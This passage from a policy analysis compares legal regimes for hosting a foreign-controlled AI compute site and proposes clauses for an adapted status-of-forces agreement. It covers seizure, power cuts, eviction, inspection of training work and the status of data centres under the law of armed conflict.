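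Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to the electricity a site needs, according to Epoch AI, so this one would need 1,000 to 1,200 megawatts. That is about what the whole Republic of Cyprus uses at its summer peak. Britain would have to build a large power station before it could put such a site in Akrotiri or Dhekelia.

Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a manufacturer's figures for the next generation of chips, with racks making up about 69% of the cost. At that ratio, racks worth about $21 billion could be removed from the test site by lorry, leaving $10 billion of the site's value in place.

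Staffing estimates differ widely. Oracle (2025), which owns the chips at Abilene, promised nearly 1,700 on-site jobs there and at a nearby expansion, while Construction Owners, a trade publication, reports about 300 permanent jobs. The test case assumes 500 people, including 150 foreign engineers.

The controller is a foreign government that owns the chips and the model weights. The host is a long-independent democracy with few advanced chips of its own. The site could have only immunities, like Estonia's servers in Luxembourg, or it could be covered by a SOFA with extra clauses for computing. The controller could also have full jurisdiction over the site under a long lease, or sovereignty over the area where it stands.

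### Four disputes

If a host court ordered the servers seized, the controller could legally refuse under all four regimes, provided the SOFA protects state-owned equipment as strongly as Germany's does. The regimes differ more in who guards the site. With immunities only, the guards are civilians under host law, and nobody could stop the police if the host government ignored its treaty. At the other sites, the police would face foreign soldiers or foreign police, and entering by force would be a much more serious step.

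The claimant could also pursue assets outside the site. If a contractor runs the cooling, a host court can freeze the contractor's bank account in the capital, and none of the four regimes would normally prevent that.

Only the adapted SOFA would give the host a right to know what the chips are training, and only because its drafters would have added that right. Luxembourg may not inspect the archives in Estonia's data embassy, and Britain tells Cyprus about operations at its sovereign bases largely as a courtesy. In every case, the controller has the practical power because it alone has the job records, while the host can only measure the site's electricity use.

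That advantage reverses if the host cuts the power. An agreement can oblige the host to keep supplying the site, but the host's engineers can still shut off the power, and an arbitrator may take months to rule. Based on the earnings Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, the test site would lose more than $50 million a day.

The controller could generate its own electricity. Oracle's plans for a data centre in New Mexico include gas turbines that run independently of the local grid. But gas usually comes through a pipe, which the host could also close, so independence from the host would need a coastal site and fuel deliveries by ship. The American base at Guantánamo relied on deliveries by ship to survive the loss of its water supply in 1964, though on a much smaller scale.

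If a site loses its network connection, a training run whose data are already on site can continue for weeks, but a service for outside users stops at once.

Finally, a new host government might tell the operator to leave. Under the first two regimes, it has the right to do so once the notice period ends. Under a lease or in a sovereign area it has no such right, and a controller with soldiers on the land can stay, as the United States has at Guantánamo. But a runway remains useful when the host is hostile, whereas a compute cluster is useless if the host cuts off its electricity. A host with no lawful way to end the arrangement also has more reason to cut the power. Two years' notice might therefore protect a compute site better than a permanent right to stay, unless the site can power itself.

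In the table, "law" means who has the legal right, and "practice" means who has the practical power. All the entries are inferences about the test site, and the named cases are the nearest precedents.

| Dispute | Immunities only | Adapted SOFA | Long lease | Sovereign area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court orders servers seized | Law: controller. Practice: host. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg | Law: controller, if the state owns them. Practice: mostly controller. Germany's 1959 agreement | Law: controller. Practice: controller. Guantánamo | Law: controller. Practice: controller. Akrotiri |
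| Host asks what is being trained | Law: controller may refuse. Practice: controller. Estonia's archives | Law: host, as far as the text provides. Practice: controller. Pine Gap | Law: controller may mostly refuse. Practice: controller. Diego Garcia treaty | Law: controller may refuse. Practice: controller. Akrotiri, 2026 |
| Host cuts power or network | Law: controller, if the text guarantees supply. Practice: host. Uranium bank in Kazakhstan | Law: controller, if the text guarantees supply. Practice: host. Flight limits in Uzbekistan, 2005 | Law: depends on the lease. Practice: host, unless the site supplies itself. Guantánamo, 1964 | Law: controller, within treaty limits. Practice: host, unless the site supplies itself. Sabotage at Dhekelia, 1961 |
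| New government orders the operator out | Law: host, after notice. Practice: host. Estonia's 24-month clause, never used | Law: host, after notice. Practice: host. France, 1966 | Law: controller, until the term ends. Practice: divided. Guantánamo and the Panama Canal Zone | Law: controller. Practice: divided. Akrotiri |

A lease or a sovereign area is clearly better than an adapted SOFA only in the last row, and only if the site has its own power. That advantage would seldom justify the political trouble of asking for the land.

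### How the answer changes with the controller

A compute site run by one state's military is the easiest case. Most SOFAs already give its soldiers a legal status, and the military may have a base with room for the building. It would have to give up selling spare computing time, which most base agreements restrict.

A private firm backed by its government is harder to match with one of these arrangements. The main example is the large campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as building on a new technology framework between the two governments. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, G42 probably owns the chips in the first cluster and OpenAI will use them. An immunity for American state property would not protect those chips.

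Washington can influence such a site through the company and the export licences instead. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its most capable models, which briefly took the models offline worldwide. So a host that relies on a foreign company's cluster also needs protection against losing access, perhaps a promise of continued service.

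This kind of controller would usually need only an ordinary commercial site, with inviolability for the weights and an investment treaty that lets the firm claim compensation if the host takes the buildings. Many pairs of countries already have such a treaty, since Leeds Beckett University (2026) counts 2,660 international investment agreements in force.

A treaty body that only monitors needs protection for its inspectors and their equipment, and a right of entry that binds every host and controller, but it doesn't need land. If it also ran a small cluster to check other parties' computing work, it could add an agreement like the one for the uranium bank.

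A coalition that operates a site should use a joint body and an agreement with the host state. A sovereign area would suit it badly, because one member would normally hold the title and become landlord to the others. States can share sovereignty, as Britain and France did in the New Hebrides until 1980, but they ran separate police forces and courts on the same islands.

### Clauses for an adapted SOFA

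An ordinary SOFA would not protect the test site's contractors, set a rule on model weights or guarantee electricity. The parties would have to change or add at least six clauses.

1. Contractors. The agreement lists the jobs that involve access to the weights, and anyone who holds one counts as part of the civilian component, whoever the employer is. The controller gets the primary right to prosecute only theft of weights and other security offences. That right lapses if a civilian court at home has not opened a case within, say, six months. The host keeps every other crime.
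2. Model weights. They count as inviolable property in any medium and anywhere in the host state, including on a stolen drive in a private flat. Police who find such a drive seal it and return it unread. The protection does not depend on who owns the hardware.
3. Inspectors. The host and the controller both consent in advance to entry by a named inspectorate within 24 hours. Inspectors may check serial numbers, power meters and records of which jobs ran on which chips, but may not copy weights.
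4. Limits on use. The text lists permitted work and says whether commercial work is on the list. The controller notifies the host of training runs above a set size and needs its consent for models that select military targets.
5. Utilities. The host supplies electricity, water and data links until the last day, even during a dispute. It may reduce them only in a real shortage, and by no more than it reduces supplies to other large users. An emergency arbitrator can order reconnection within days, and a deposit in a third country pays for each day of unlawful interruption.
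6. Exit. Either side gives two years' notice, and neither may give it soon after a major installation of chips. The controller may export everything on the import register, while an inspector ticks off the serial numbers. The host pays the remaining value of the buildings and substations.

The exit clause needs the longer period partly because of the site's size. With only 180 days, crews would have to remove about 30 racks a day. A host would probably resist the fifth clause most, since governments don't like to promise a foreign cluster electricity while their own factories go without.

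### When a data centre becomes a military target

An agreement binds only the states that sign it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. According to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Brookings concludes that no agreement with the host can guarantee a site's physical safety.

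The law of armed conflict protects some data centres. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Otherwise it is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it.

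Whether a compute site is a military objective depends mostly on its present and planned use. The test site is one if it runs a targeting model during a war or retrains one on fresh intelligence. If it trained that model a year earlier and now does only weather forecasting, its past work does not make it a military objective. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough either, because the particular building has to serve the military. SMEX, a digital rights group, notes that Iran's Tasnim news agency warned that American companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets, which is a much broader view.

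On the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish a target's role before firing. Just Security found no public evidence that any military used the three sites. If no military was using them or about to, the deliberate strikes were unlawful. The accepted test does not exempt data centres, though SMEX holds that they should never be lawful targets.

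Mixed use is worse for civilians because the whole building can become a target once one part of it serves the military. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible target, such as hospital records on the next rack, counts when weighing whether an attack is excessive. The United States and Israel do not count it, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must.

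A SOFA exists for armed forces, and Britain has promised to develop its Cyprus areas only for military purposes. The military link that would justify putting a cluster under either arrangement could also make it a lawful target under the law of armed conflict. A civilian body with only immunities would be less protected from the host, but it would have a better claim to protection from the host's enemies.

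A controller can reduce the danger by keeping military work in a separate building with its own power and network. States must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from attack. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) said that running military AI on infrastructure shared with civilian services could itself raise legal concerns. The fourth clause above should therefore specify which buildings may be used for military work.

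The host has its own reason to insist on this. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) warns that armies may depend on data centres in neutral countries, which could tempt an enemy to strike far outside the war zone. Staff are also at risk, because civilian engineers are protected from attack only if they take no direct part in hostilities, and the law is unsettled on whether running a dual-use data centre could count as doing so.

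Legal protection will not deter every attacker. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes Iran's strikes on data centres as partly a way to hurt America's Gulf allies and use up their air defences, and the strikes would have served those aims whatever the servers were being used for.

The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that most of the planned five-gigawatt campus will probably become a network of sites across the country, some perhaps underground or inside mountains. The first phase, which Iran threatened in April, stands near an air base that hosts American troops. Dispersal favors immunities or a SOFA, which can cover a list of buildings and add new ones by exchange of notes. A lease or a sovereign area suits one large fenced campus, and few hosts would agree to a dozen small enclaves.

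An owner would also find it hard to recover its losses from the host. Many investment treaties promise foreign investors "full protection and security", but tribunals usually read this as a duty of reasonable care. In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to compensate a Hong Kong company for a shrimp farm lost in fighting with rebels, because the government had not taken reasonable precautions. A host that had tried to shoot down the drones would have a good legal defence.

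### Does immunity hide too much, or protect too little?

One objection to strong immunity is that it hides misuse. A controller might train a system to monitor the host's citizens, and under a lease like Diego Garcia's, host officials could not enter to check. The history of foreign bases supports this worry, including the undisclosed radar in Cyprus and the long lawsuit over Ramstein.

But a site can be protected from seizure without keeping its use secret. The clauses above let an inspector read the job records without giving a bailiff the right to remove the machines. This works less well for the public than for the host government, which may know about the misuse and approve of it. Australian ministers claim full knowledge of Pine Gap, and voters have to take their word for it. Requiring the inspectorate to publish a yearly summary of the kinds of work done would help at a civilian site,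 but at a military site the controller would classify most of it, so the objection largely stands there.

A host country with few chips of its own would be tempted to seize the site, because 400,000 chips would make it a significant AI power. Stronger immunity would probably not prevent this, since a government willing to break a short treaty on immunities would probably break a longer one too. Stronger wording would mainly make it clear that any seizure was the government's own decision, for which it owes compensation.

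The controller can protect the weights better by technical means. It can store them encrypted, keep the keys in its own country, and have the machines erase their working memory if someone breaks in. A host that seized the site would then get the chips but not the model. The host would also need spare parts and software updates from suppliers that the controller's government may be able to cut off, so the seized cluster would lose value faster than an ordinary one.

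Secrecy seems a more serious worry than seizure in a stable democracy, where seizure is unlikely and misuse could go unnoticed for years. Where a coup is a real possibility, the risk of seizure matters more, but no wording in the agreement would reduce it much, so the controller would do better to keep its most valuable weights elsewhere.
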